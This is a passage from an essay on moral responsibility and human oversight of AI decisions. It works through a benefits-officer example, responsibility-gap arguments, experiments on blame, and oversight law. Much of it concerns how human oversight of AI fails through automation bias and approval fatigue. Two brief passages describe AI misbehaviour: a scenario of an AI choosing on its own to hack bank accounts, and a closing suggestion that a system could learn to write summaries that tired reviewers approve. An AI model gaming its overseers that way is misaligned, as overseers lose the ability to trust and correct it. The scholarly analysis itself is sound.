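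Under the last part of Matthias's formula, the control condition requires more than being able to press either "confirm" or "overturn", and an officer with fifteen seconds per file doesn't meet it. Pressure also weakens control. If the agency disciplines anyone who overturns more than one refusal in fifty, the officer can still overturn a refusal, but the risk of discipline may excuse them for not doing so, at least in doubtful cases.

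The officer also knows that a refusal can cost a family its income, but doesn't know that this family is entitled. That ignorance excuses the officer with the forged file, but not the one who never opened the file. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) explains that ignorance is no excuse for someone who should have known. A driver who runs a red light and causes an accident can't escape responsibility by claiming never to have heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

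A harder case is an officer who reads the file, finds nothing wrong with the claim, and knows that the system also uses bank data that officers can't see. The system is usually right, so the officer defers to it, and this time it is wrong. Deferring was not careless in the way skipping the file was, and it may have been the choice most likely to be right. Yet if the family asks why they lost their income, the officer can say only that the system recommended it, which explains the decision but doesn't justify it. How much blame the officer deserves then depends largely on whether the officer could have asked for the bank data or passed the claim to someone with access to it.

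### Negligence and earlier choices

Negligence is a failure to take the care one owes to others. Blaming people for it can seem unfair, because they often don't notice the risk at the time. For example, an officer confirming their fortieth refusal in ten minutes isn't thinking about the family affected.

One answer, which philosophers call tracing, is to look for an earlier choice that the person made knowingly. If the officer decided at nine o'clock to clear the queue without opening any files, knowing that some of the refusals would be wrong, their accountability for the fortieth click traces back to that decision.

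Tracing also covers people who have no control when the harm happens. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could do nothing during the seizure, but knew beforehand that one might happen, could weigh that risk against the wish to drive, and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that losing control of an event doesn't remove responsibility for it. The officer who set the sixty-day rule and went to lunch is in the same position.

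Tracing fails when the person made no earlier choice they can be blamed for. If the driver had never had a seizure and had no reason to expect one, nothing they did that morning was reckless. Something similar can happen gradually at the benefits agency. The officer reads every file in January, finds that the system is nearly always right, and by June barely glances at the files, without ever having decided to stop reading them.

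Someone who still wants to blame this officer has to argue that the lapse itself was a fault, because the job required attention and a person in that job could have sustained it. Whether a person could have sustained it is partly an empirical question. If hardly anyone can keep reading carefully after months of correct recommendations, it makes more sense to trace the blame to a manager who knew this and changed nothing.

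### Character, reasons and regard

Even when both conditions hold, it is not obvious what the officer is liable to. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker later added answerability. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) describes Shoemaker's version, in which each notion is a way of assessing something different about a person and has its own typical emotions.

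| Notion | What it assesses | Typical emotions | Applied to the officer who did not open the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character, meaning what the person cares about and is committed to | Admiration, disdain | Does the carelessness reflect who they are? |
| Answerability | Judgement, meaning their reasons for acting | Pride, regret | Can they justify confirming the refusal unread? |
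| Accountability | Regard, meaning the weight they gave to other people's interests | Resentment, indignation | Did they give the family's interests too little weight? |

The answers can differ. Tollon imagines a considerate partner who snaps and shouts after weeks of stress at work. The outburst doesn't reflect what this person stands for, so disdain would be out of place. Similarly, an officer who has been conscientious for years might leave files unread in the week after a funeral. The officer's character is not at fault, but the family can still ask why nobody read their claim, and may still resent the neglect. Another officer reads the file with great care but misapplies a rule about savings. That officer has to answer for a bad judgement, despite having given the family's interests due weight.

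Moral accountability, as defined at the start, includes what Shoemaker calls answerability and accountability, but not what he calls attributability. The family can have a complaint against the officer without any view of the officer's character.

Political scientists often use "accountability" in a more institutional sense. Mark Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The officer's forum could be a supervisor, an appeals tribunal or an ombudsman.

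Such a relation can exist without any fault, because a tribunal may question an officer who did everything right. It can also be missing when a careless officer has wronged the family, because no forum can call that officer to explain if the agency keeps no record of who confirmed which refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) treat the loss of public accountability as one of four separate gaps that AI can open, so a tribunal might get full answers from the agency and still find nobody to blame.

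### Whether accountability requires a feeling

None of these notions requires the officer to feel anything, either when they click or afterwards. Regret may be a fitting response to one's own bad judgement, but the judgement was bad even if the officer feels no regret.

The most likely objection comes from philosophers who follow Strawson and tie responsibility to people's emotional responses to one another. Tollon's discussion of psychopaths shows how this might work. Psychopaths can't see things from the point of view of the people they harm, so on Shoemaker's account it isn't fitting to hold them accountable, although others can still think badly of their character and expect reasons from them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* sets a related condition, that praise and punishment make sense only for someone whom other people's reactions can affect, physically or mentally.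 The chapter therefore concludes that it is absurd to hold present AI systems morally responsible.

These conditions concern what a person is able to feel or understand. The officer who spent an hour at a screen confirming forty refusals and felt nothing in particular still has that ability, and would probably feel dreadful if the family were sitting across the desk.

An officer who could never feel guilt would be a harder case. On Shoemaker's account, they would have to give their reasons, but resentment towards them might be unfitting. Even here, it is unclear whether the missing emotion excuses them. They might be excused because they don't understand why the family's interests matter, and someone who fully understood this but felt nothing would seem to have no excuse. A follower of Strawson may doubt that anyone could fully understand it without emotion. That dispute doesn't affect an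 ordinary officer, who can feel guilt, so accountability does not depend on what the officer happens to feel on the day.

### The responsibility gap

If control and knowledge are necessary for accountability, there may be harms for which nobody meets the conditions. Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would make such harms common:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
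2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. Nobody else has that control either.
4. So for some harms there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap, and adds that society can't close it by giving up the machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, since the lift had altered its own settings. The wait also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

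*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) spells out another necessary step in the argument, that the machine isn't the kind of agent that could be responsible.

The gap argument appears not to cover the benefits officer, provided the officer can supervise the system. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every diagnosis made by a cancer-detection system and take responsibility for it. He calls this the trivial solution and sets it aside because the system is meant for places that have no experts. The officer is such a checker. But Matthias also says that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them. The gap argument therefore does apply to an officer who has fifteen seconds per file or can't see the data behind a recommendation.

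The second premise is weaker than it was for lifts. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. If the developer locks a benefits system's settings before the agency installs it, the agency can test the system on last year's claims and count its mistakes. The agency can then estimate how many families the system will wrongly refuse next year, though it can't predict which ones.

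That matters because the first premise can be read too strictly. Oimann and Tollon report Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a commander who can't control the particular harm an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of it. The epileptic driver shows why controlling the risk may be enough. Matthias anticipates this argument and rejects it because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best is no guarantee against error, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. His standard seems too demanding, since the driver also knew only that a seizure was possible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers a better one. Someone who chooses to use a system is responsible for the kinds of harm they could and should have foreseen, and there may be a real responsibility gap where a harm was unforeseeable.

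### Three replies to the gap

*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* lists Köhler and colleagues among the philosophers who deny that there is a new problem. On this view, everyday ideas about responsibility, especially negligence, already cover most harms that involve AI. For example, a manager who bought the system without testing it on old claims was negligent, and so was an officer who had time to read but didn't.

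*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* summarises Peter Königs's argument that the responsibility gap is a mirage. He says a genuine gap exists only if nobody can be responsible for a harm, the system's autonomy is the reason, and nobody acted carelessly or maliciously. Few real cases meet all three conditions.

*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* objects to Königs's claim about autonomous systems with the example of a diagnostic tool built in a garage incubator by many people, each working on a small part. Each contributed too little to be responsible for all the harm the tool does, and together they aren't organised enough to count as a group agent. Königs could answer that this gap comes from the number of people involved, not from the tool's autonomy. That would save his claim, but there would still be no one responsible for all the harm to patients.

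*Flexible practices.* Daniel Tigard also holds that there is no responsibility gap. As Oimann and Tollon describe his view, people hold one another responsible in various ways and adapt these to new circumstances, so responsibility does not depend on any single response. If no one is a suitable target for blame, people can still demand answers. People do behave this way, but that does not show that the adapted practice is just. For example, people could adapt to AI by always blaming the person closest to it, even when that person was not at fault.

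*Abundance.* Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that AI leaves too many responsible parties. He understands responsibility as answerability, and holds that people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. For the family's refusal, this could include the officer, the manager, the developers and whoever compiled the records. Each can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because others' involvement excuses nobody. The practical difficulty is that calling everyone to answer is unfeasible, while picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

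Accidents for which several people are responsible predate AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed. The hard part was establishing who was responsible for what.

Kiener's reply addresses only half of Matthias's worry. Matthias counts a person as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves when asked, or if others may rightly resent or censure them. Kiener's many answerable parties can all explain themselves, but if none of them was at fault, the family still has nobody they can rightly resent.

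Kiener replies that the absence of blame leaves a gap only if blame is needed, and that where people reliably answer for harm, it is needed only if their answers reveal a fault. This seems right for the forged file. The agency can pay the arrears, apologise, and improve its checks for forgeries, and if nobody was careless, the family loses nothing by having no one to blame. The argument is more doubtful when the answers are incomplete. When everyone in a large organisation explains their own small part, a real fault can be very hard to see.

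The replies work best together. Negligence covers the unread file, tracing covers the sixty-day rule, and the demand for answers covers much of what remains. They leave few cases in which an officer confirms a wrongful refusal and nobody is accountable, and in most of those the harm was nobody's fault.

### Experiments in which people blame the human

What observers do is another matter. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Everyone read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. The human member's partner was either an AI system or a colleague. Later, the team turned out to have made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't reveal which member had made it. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the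 human member. (When both members were human, the number refers to the first one.)

| Experiment | Human member | Average with an AI partner | Average with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (302 people) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Second (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Second, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Third (296 people) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
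| Fourth (601 people) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Fourth | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Pairing someone with an AI system raised their share by 7 to about 13 points in every comparison, even when participants were judging themselves, although they gave themselves less than they gave others. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all four produced the same result. The paper gives the first figure in the second row as both 64.6 and 65.6, and the lower one fits its other results.

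Participants disagreed widely about how responsible they were. In the first experiment, their ratings with an AI partner had a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly along the whole slider. Many participants must therefore have given themselves nearly all of the responsibility or nearly none, and the average of 48 probably describes few of them.

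The proposed explanation is that people see an AI system as less free to choose than a human colleague. Participants in the second experiment rated the human's relative autonomy higher when the partner was an AI system, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that the AI partner added to the human's share of responsibility. But they rated autonomy straight after responsibility, on similar sliders between the same two parties, so someone who had just moved the responsibility slider towards the human would probably move the autonomy slider the same way.

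The extra points are not necessarily a bias. The paper suggests that an even split was the right answer because nothing in the story incriminated either member. That is reasonable for two people, but if an AI system can't be morally accountable, half of the blame can't belong to it. The human doesn't necessarily deserve that half either, since it might belong to the bank's managers or the system's developer, who weren't options on the slider.

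Despite an apparent conflict, these results may be compatible with the findings that cadets felt less responsible when an AI system advised them and that readers assigned less responsibility to a human as AI involvement in a legal decision grew. Those studies compared more AI assistance with less, while the bank experiments compared an AI partner with a human one. An officer could feel less responsible with the system than when working alone, and observers could still blame them more than they would blame an officer who had relied on a colleague.

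### Experiments that swap the roles

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) let people rate each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100, so that blaming one didn't require excusing another. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. The 50 people who read it rated the system's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

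Carro and Lagnado then varied who made the decisions, using new participants. The user received far more blame than the system when the user ordered the hacking, but less when the system chose to hack on its own. They then swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a human carried them out. The table compares the blame for each act in the original and swapped stories, which separate groups of participants read.

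| What the party did | Average blame if human | Average blame if an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more for every act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI system as less autonomous, which is close to the explanation for the bank results. Their explanation fits the second row best, since a human can refuse a criminal order, while readers may have assumed that an AI system could not.

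The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to, because participants had different information. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, readers knew that the system had chosen the crime and that the user had asked for something harmless. In the bank scenario, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and people blamed the human by default. In 2023, Longin and colleagues found that people assign some responsibility to a car's warning system if it uses AI, even though they regard it as a mere tool. Observers therefore assign some blame to AI systems, but they blame a human more for the same act.

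No story in either set has a human unknowingly approve an AI system's wrong recommendation. The swapped stories come closest, because the person acts last, after the machine's output, and they suggest that the public would blame the officer heavily. The comparison is limited because hacking is an obvious crime, while a wrongful refusal can look exactly like a rightful one.

Two further results show how much the ratings depend on how the story is told. In one version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks. Readers rated the developer's blame at about 78. In a companion version, the user asked only for money and the developer had skipped the tests. The user's ratings were clearly lower than in the story without a developer, while the system's hardly changed.

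In another version, they described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions.

### What the ratings are evidence of

Oimann and Tollon describe a disagreement among philosophers that affects how much data on observers' blame can prove. On one view, a person's conduct and capacities determine whether they are responsible, and other people's reactions are at best a fairly good guide. On the other view, which they trace to Strawson, being responsible consists in being someone whom people hold responsible.

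If readers' reactions are only a guide to how much blame the user deserves, their reliability matters, and the experiments offer a test of this. The blame readers assigned to the user nearly halved when the story divided the machine into two parts, a change that should have made little difference. The longer description may have made the user's role look more remote, but that shouldn't make anyone less culpable for the same request.

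Even on the second view, a survey can't settle who is responsible, because a reaction also has to be fitting, and ratings can show only that it is common. Oimann and Tollon point out that if most people began to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that the children were responsible. Ratings may not even capture a reaction in Strawson's sense, since someone who moves a slider after reading about an imaginary bank doesn't necessarily resent anybody.

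Ratings can still support a normative argument by supplying a factual premise. If it is wrong to expose employees to public blame for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent, then evidence that observers tend to blame the human counts against giving the officer fifteen seconds per file. The moral premise does not come from the survey, but without the survey one might have assumed the public would blame the software. The ratings may also help predict court decisions because, as Carro and Lagnado note, judgments of legal causation often rest on common sense. They describe their own work as descriptive, not normative.

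The reasons people give for their ratings may deserve more weight than the ratings themselves because, unlike an average of 65 on a slider, they can be checked. When Carro and Lagnado asked readers of the basic story to explain their ratings, about a quarter of the explanations mentioned what each party had intended or could foresee, a fifth mentioned autonomy, and slightly fewer mentioned a broken norm. A tribunal hearing the family's case could find out whether the officer had opened the file, how long they had to read it, and what they would have learned from it.

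## Which notion human-in-the-loop policies depend on

A tribunal can learn what the officer did and was able to do by finding out whether they opened the file and how long they had to read it. Laws on human oversight similarly list what the overseeing person must be able to understand and do, but not how that person should feel. Feeling responsible could still matter in practice if officers who feel it catch more wrongful refusals than officers who don't.

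### What three legal texts require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges the companies that supply these systems to make five things possible for the people who oversee them:

- to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults
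- to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias
- to interpret the output correctly
- to disregard, override or reverse the output
- to stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the overseer.

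These rules would very probably cover the benefits officer's system, since Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes access to essential services among the fields in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the rules do not apply yet, because an amending regulation took effect a few days before the original date of 2 August 2026 and postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

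The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Under *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public agency would more likely rely on a law, for which the article requires only "suitable measures", but PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* recommends the same three safeguards in that case.

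Article 22 does not specify what the intervening person must know. PANELFIT's more demanding guidance says that the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the claimant provides.

The word "solely" in Article 22 makes causal contribution legally relevant. An agency whose officer confirms every refusal without reading it could claim that a human took part in each decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the officer's click probably wouldn't exempt the refusals from Article 22. A court would have to look at how the officer worked, because a careful officer who agrees with the system also gets a low contribution score.

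The third text is the United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a human in the loop, since it permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials first.

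The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase still lacks a clear definition. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would add detail by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

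| Text | What the human must be able to do | What the human must know | Wording about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Monitor the system, override its output, stop it | Its capacities and limits, how to interpret its output, the risk of over-reliance | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene (and, according to guidance, change the decision) | Not specified (according to guidance, all the relevant data) | None |
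| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise judgement over the use of force, activate and deactivate functions | How the system works, its limits and its current status | None |

A few phrases in these policies come close to describing a feeling. The AI Act requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, but an officer can be aware of it and not care. The Pentagon requires operators to use "appropriate care", which is a standard of conduct, and says its personnel "remain responsible" for AI, a status they have whether or not they feel it. Lawmakers had good reason not to require a feeling. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it would be to enforce even the awareness requirement, and an inspector would find it harder still to check whether an officer feels responsible.

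### What the human is there for

Lawmakers often add a human to an automated process without deciding what that person should achieve. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticized this in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) and distinguished nine roles that such a person might play. Five of them apply to the officer: correcting errors, providing someone to hold accountable, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, and slowing the process down.

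To correct errors, the officer must be able to tell which outcomes are wrong and change them. The relevant notion is causal contribution guided by that judgment, since random overrides also contribute causally but correct almost no errors. An officer who finds and reverses the mistaken refusals has fully met this requirement, even if they were bored and thought of the results as the system's.

A policy meant to provide someone to hold accountable depends on moral accountability, which requires control and knowledge. The agency can't make an officer morally accountable by recording their name beside each refusal. If the only aim is to compensate families, the agency doesn't need an accountable officer, because the law can make the agency pay without proof of anyone's fault.

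Giving reasons depends on the part of accountability that Shoemaker calls answerability. The officer has to know why the claim failed and give those reasons. An officer who confirms a refusal without reading it and then writes the family a plausible explanation has not given them the reason for the decision. This role does not require any particular feeling either.

Felt responsibility matters most plausibly when the human's role is to respect the person affected. A family might reasonably object to losing its income because of a decision by someone who didn't care what happened to it. Suppose, however, that two officers both read the file closely, listen to the family and are ready to change their minds, but one is troubled by the case and the other finds it dull. The family would probably prefer the first, but it's hard to see what complaint they would have against the second, who gave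 their interests full weight. Respect here requires that the officer listens and could be persuaded. An agency that instead trained its officers to display concern would be offering families something worse.

Slowing the process doesn't depend on any of these notions. A timer that held every refusal for two days would slow it and give the family time to send a missing document. An officer adds something beyond the delay only if they use the time.

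None of the five purposes requires a sense of agency. If the officers' binding scores halved when the agency installed the system, but the officers kept finding the incorrect refusals and explaining the correct ones, the human in the loop would still serve all five.

### Effective oversight and meaningful human control

Sterz and colleagues, whose four conditions for effective oversight came up in connection with pseudo-choices, begin with the purpose of reducing risk. At the benefits agency, their conditions would mean roughly this:

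- *Causal power.* When the officer overturns a refusal, the family gets paid. The condition fails if a later stage of the software reinstates the refusal.
- *Access to knowledge.* The officer can see the evidence behind the recommendation and has time to read it.
- *Self-control.* The officer can keep their attention on the fortieth file, and is not too tired or too frightened of their manager to act on what they find.
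- *Fitting intentions.* The officer is trying to catch wrongful refusals, not just to empty the queue.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This connects the first two purposes of a human in the loop. An agency that only wants someone to blame still can't achieve that by putting a powerless officer in front of a screen. Allowing the officer fifteen seconds per file makes the check useless and, for the same reason, gives the officer an excuse.

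The reverse doesn't hold. The officer who had time to read the file but didn't open it is accountable, yet useless as a safeguard. That officer meets the first three conditions, or could have met them, but fails the fourth.

Felt responsibility could be one source of fitting intentions, but an officer may also check carefully out of professional pride, because a colleague audits a sample of the files, or because promotion depends on it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on Sterz and colleagues to advise that overseers should want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work where doing it well is rewarded. They recommend removing targets for the volume of work and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

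The software can also discourage an overseer. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them, because a model's response to correction depends on how its developer trained it, and a user whose corrections fail can only start again. The same article cites a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors it relied on to grade its models' answers, because they had AI do the grading. Smaller quotas might have done more to prevent this than an appeal to the contractors' sense of responsibility.

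In a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons and vehicles, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive in the situation. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one designer or user, not necessarily the person at the screen, who understands what the system can do and its likely effects.

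The officer's rule about old bank statements satisfies the tracing condition, since the officer chose the rule and understood it. But it fails the tracking condition, because whether a family needs support has nothing to do with whether its statement is sixty-one days old. A system that learned from thousands of past decisions might do the reverse, responding very well to need even though nobody at the agency or the developer understood it well enough to satisfy tracing.

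Neither condition requires a human in the loop, so a well-designed system could satisfy both without anyone confirming its decisions. Having an officer click through refusals from a badly designed system satisfies neither. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises a study in which experts in military operations, philosophy and engineering similarly saw meaningful human control as extending well beyond having a human in the loop, with cognitive, moral, organisational and technical dimensions.

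Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of tracing also requires that the person understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of what the system does. This requirement is closer to felt responsibility than anything in the three legal texts, but it still concerns belief. An officer can know that a family would be right to resent a careless refusal and feel nothing about it until the family calls.

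### Whether feeling responsible makes people check better

The best-known evidence that responsibility improves checking comes from aviation psychology. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people work on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They measured automation bias by two kinds of error: missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and following the aid's advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who expected to have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of this bias.

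The experiment changed people's situation by changing whether they expected to have to justify themselves. This may have worked through felt responsibility, or equally through a wish not to look foolish. The practical lesson for the agency is to have someone review the officers' decisions and ask about them. The subject of the questions also matters, because an officer who has to account for the length of the queue has a reason to read less.

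In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who reported having internalised a sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This supports the idea that feeling responsible helps, and shows that telling people they are accountable may not produce the feeling. The support is weak because the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

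The participants in these older studies could find the errors by looking at the right instrument. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a newer trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that suggests what happens when an error is harder to see. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

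The final accuracy figure is slightly better than it looks. If the system was wrong every time in the final block, physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice, so they rejected it more often than they followed it. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, a more severe failure than most overseers will face. Even so, a physician who had realised that the system was always wrong would not have followed it in four cases out of ten.

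In the trial, one group of physicians formed their own opinion before seeing the system's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method to stop the system's answer from anchoring the person's judgement. It didn't improve performance. In the final block, that group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The gap may be partly due to chance because the trial had so few physicians. More than a third of them were also still in training.

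Most of the physicians in the trial failed to notice that the system had broken down, even though they knew they were taking part in an experiment and presumably wanted to do well. This suggests that motivation can't replace the ability to see an error. The officer with the forged file, for example, could not have detected the forgery by being more conscientious. The trial's evidence on this point is indirect, because, as Neely describes it, the trial neither varied nor measured motivation.

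Strong feelings of responsibility could make the results worse. Some of Douer and Meyer's students would have done better if they had copied the automated aid instead of adding their own judgement. An officer who feels responsible for every family might overturn refusals on a hunch. That would spare some families a wrongful refusal, but it would also add mistakes if the officer's hunches are worse than the system's recommendations. The opposite risk is that people accept responsibility for a system but trust it too much to keep watching it, as the study of self-driving cars suggests.

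The agency could test the premise by telling a random half of its officers that they will have to explain some of their refusals to the claimants in person. It would then plant fictitious claims with wrong recommendations in every officer's queue and ask all the officers to rate how responsible they feel for the outcomes. If the first group caught more of the planted errors without overturning more of the correct refusals, and the improvement came from the officers whose felt responsibility had risen most, that would support the premise. If the first group caught more errors but its ratings stayed the same, the agency should keep the meetings with claimants and disregard felt responsibility.

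### Blame for the person in the loop

For some policies, it matters whether a human is in the loop or merely "on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop oversight as stronger but slower, and as degrading into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. On-the-loop oversight is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which declines over time.

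*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether ordinary people see a moral difference between the two. In the first of two experiments, 260 people read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. Depending on the version, a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene in them, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

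Ratings of the system hardly changed between versions. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, but clearly different when the nurse had no control. That difference was largest for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations. The paper concludes that people are largely insensitive to whether someone is in the loop or on it.

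Similar averages don't rule out a difference, and the paper doesn't report a direct test for one. With about 87 people per version, the experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Still, participants may have had good reason to treat the two nurses alike. The legal distinction concerns who has to act for a decision to take effect, but each nurse could have prevented the death. If both had the same time and information, the usual conditions of control and knowledge would make them about equally accountable.

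The second experiment, with 520 people, combined the three arrangements with systems that either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board somewhat more when the system failed these conditions. The paper calls the effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The nurse's ratings did not change detectably.

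That pattern resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term for cases where a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, lost control of the aircraft. Public discussion was much more about the pilots' mistakes than about the automation that had left them unprepared.

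The experiments add to Elish's argument by suggesting that people may still blame the person nearest to the harm after a bad design is exposed. They don't show that people blamed the nurse unfairly, since that depends on what the nurse could have noticed. An agency can't assume that the public will excuse its officers once people learn about the fifteen seconds per file. It would have to protect them itself, for example by recording how much time they had for each decision.

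*In the loop, out of sync* also argues that rules for assigning responsibility need to make sense to ordinary people, who may otherwise see them as arbitrary and stop complying. That is a reason to explain the rules, but a poor reason to match them to public reactions. Doing so in this case would leave the officer as exposed under a bad system as under a good one.

### Objections to the requirement

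Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. It also argues that a requirement that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes faulty systems look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. For example, if the agency announced that an officer reviews every refusal, politicians and claimants might stop asking how often the system is wrong.

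Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that doing oversight makes people worse at it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are for the rare times it fails. People who approve one request after another also develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and stop looking closely at what they approve.

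They focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out long series of actions and produce more information than anyone can follow. The officer has the simpler task of judging one recommendation at a time, but fatigue and loss of practice could still affect them, and new recruits might never learn to assess a claim without the system's help.

Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If the developer of the benefits system counts every confirmed refusal as correct, the forty refusals that an officer confirmed without reading count as forty correct decisions. The system could then learn to write summaries that tired officers accept quickly, so the officers' lapses would make later ones more likely.

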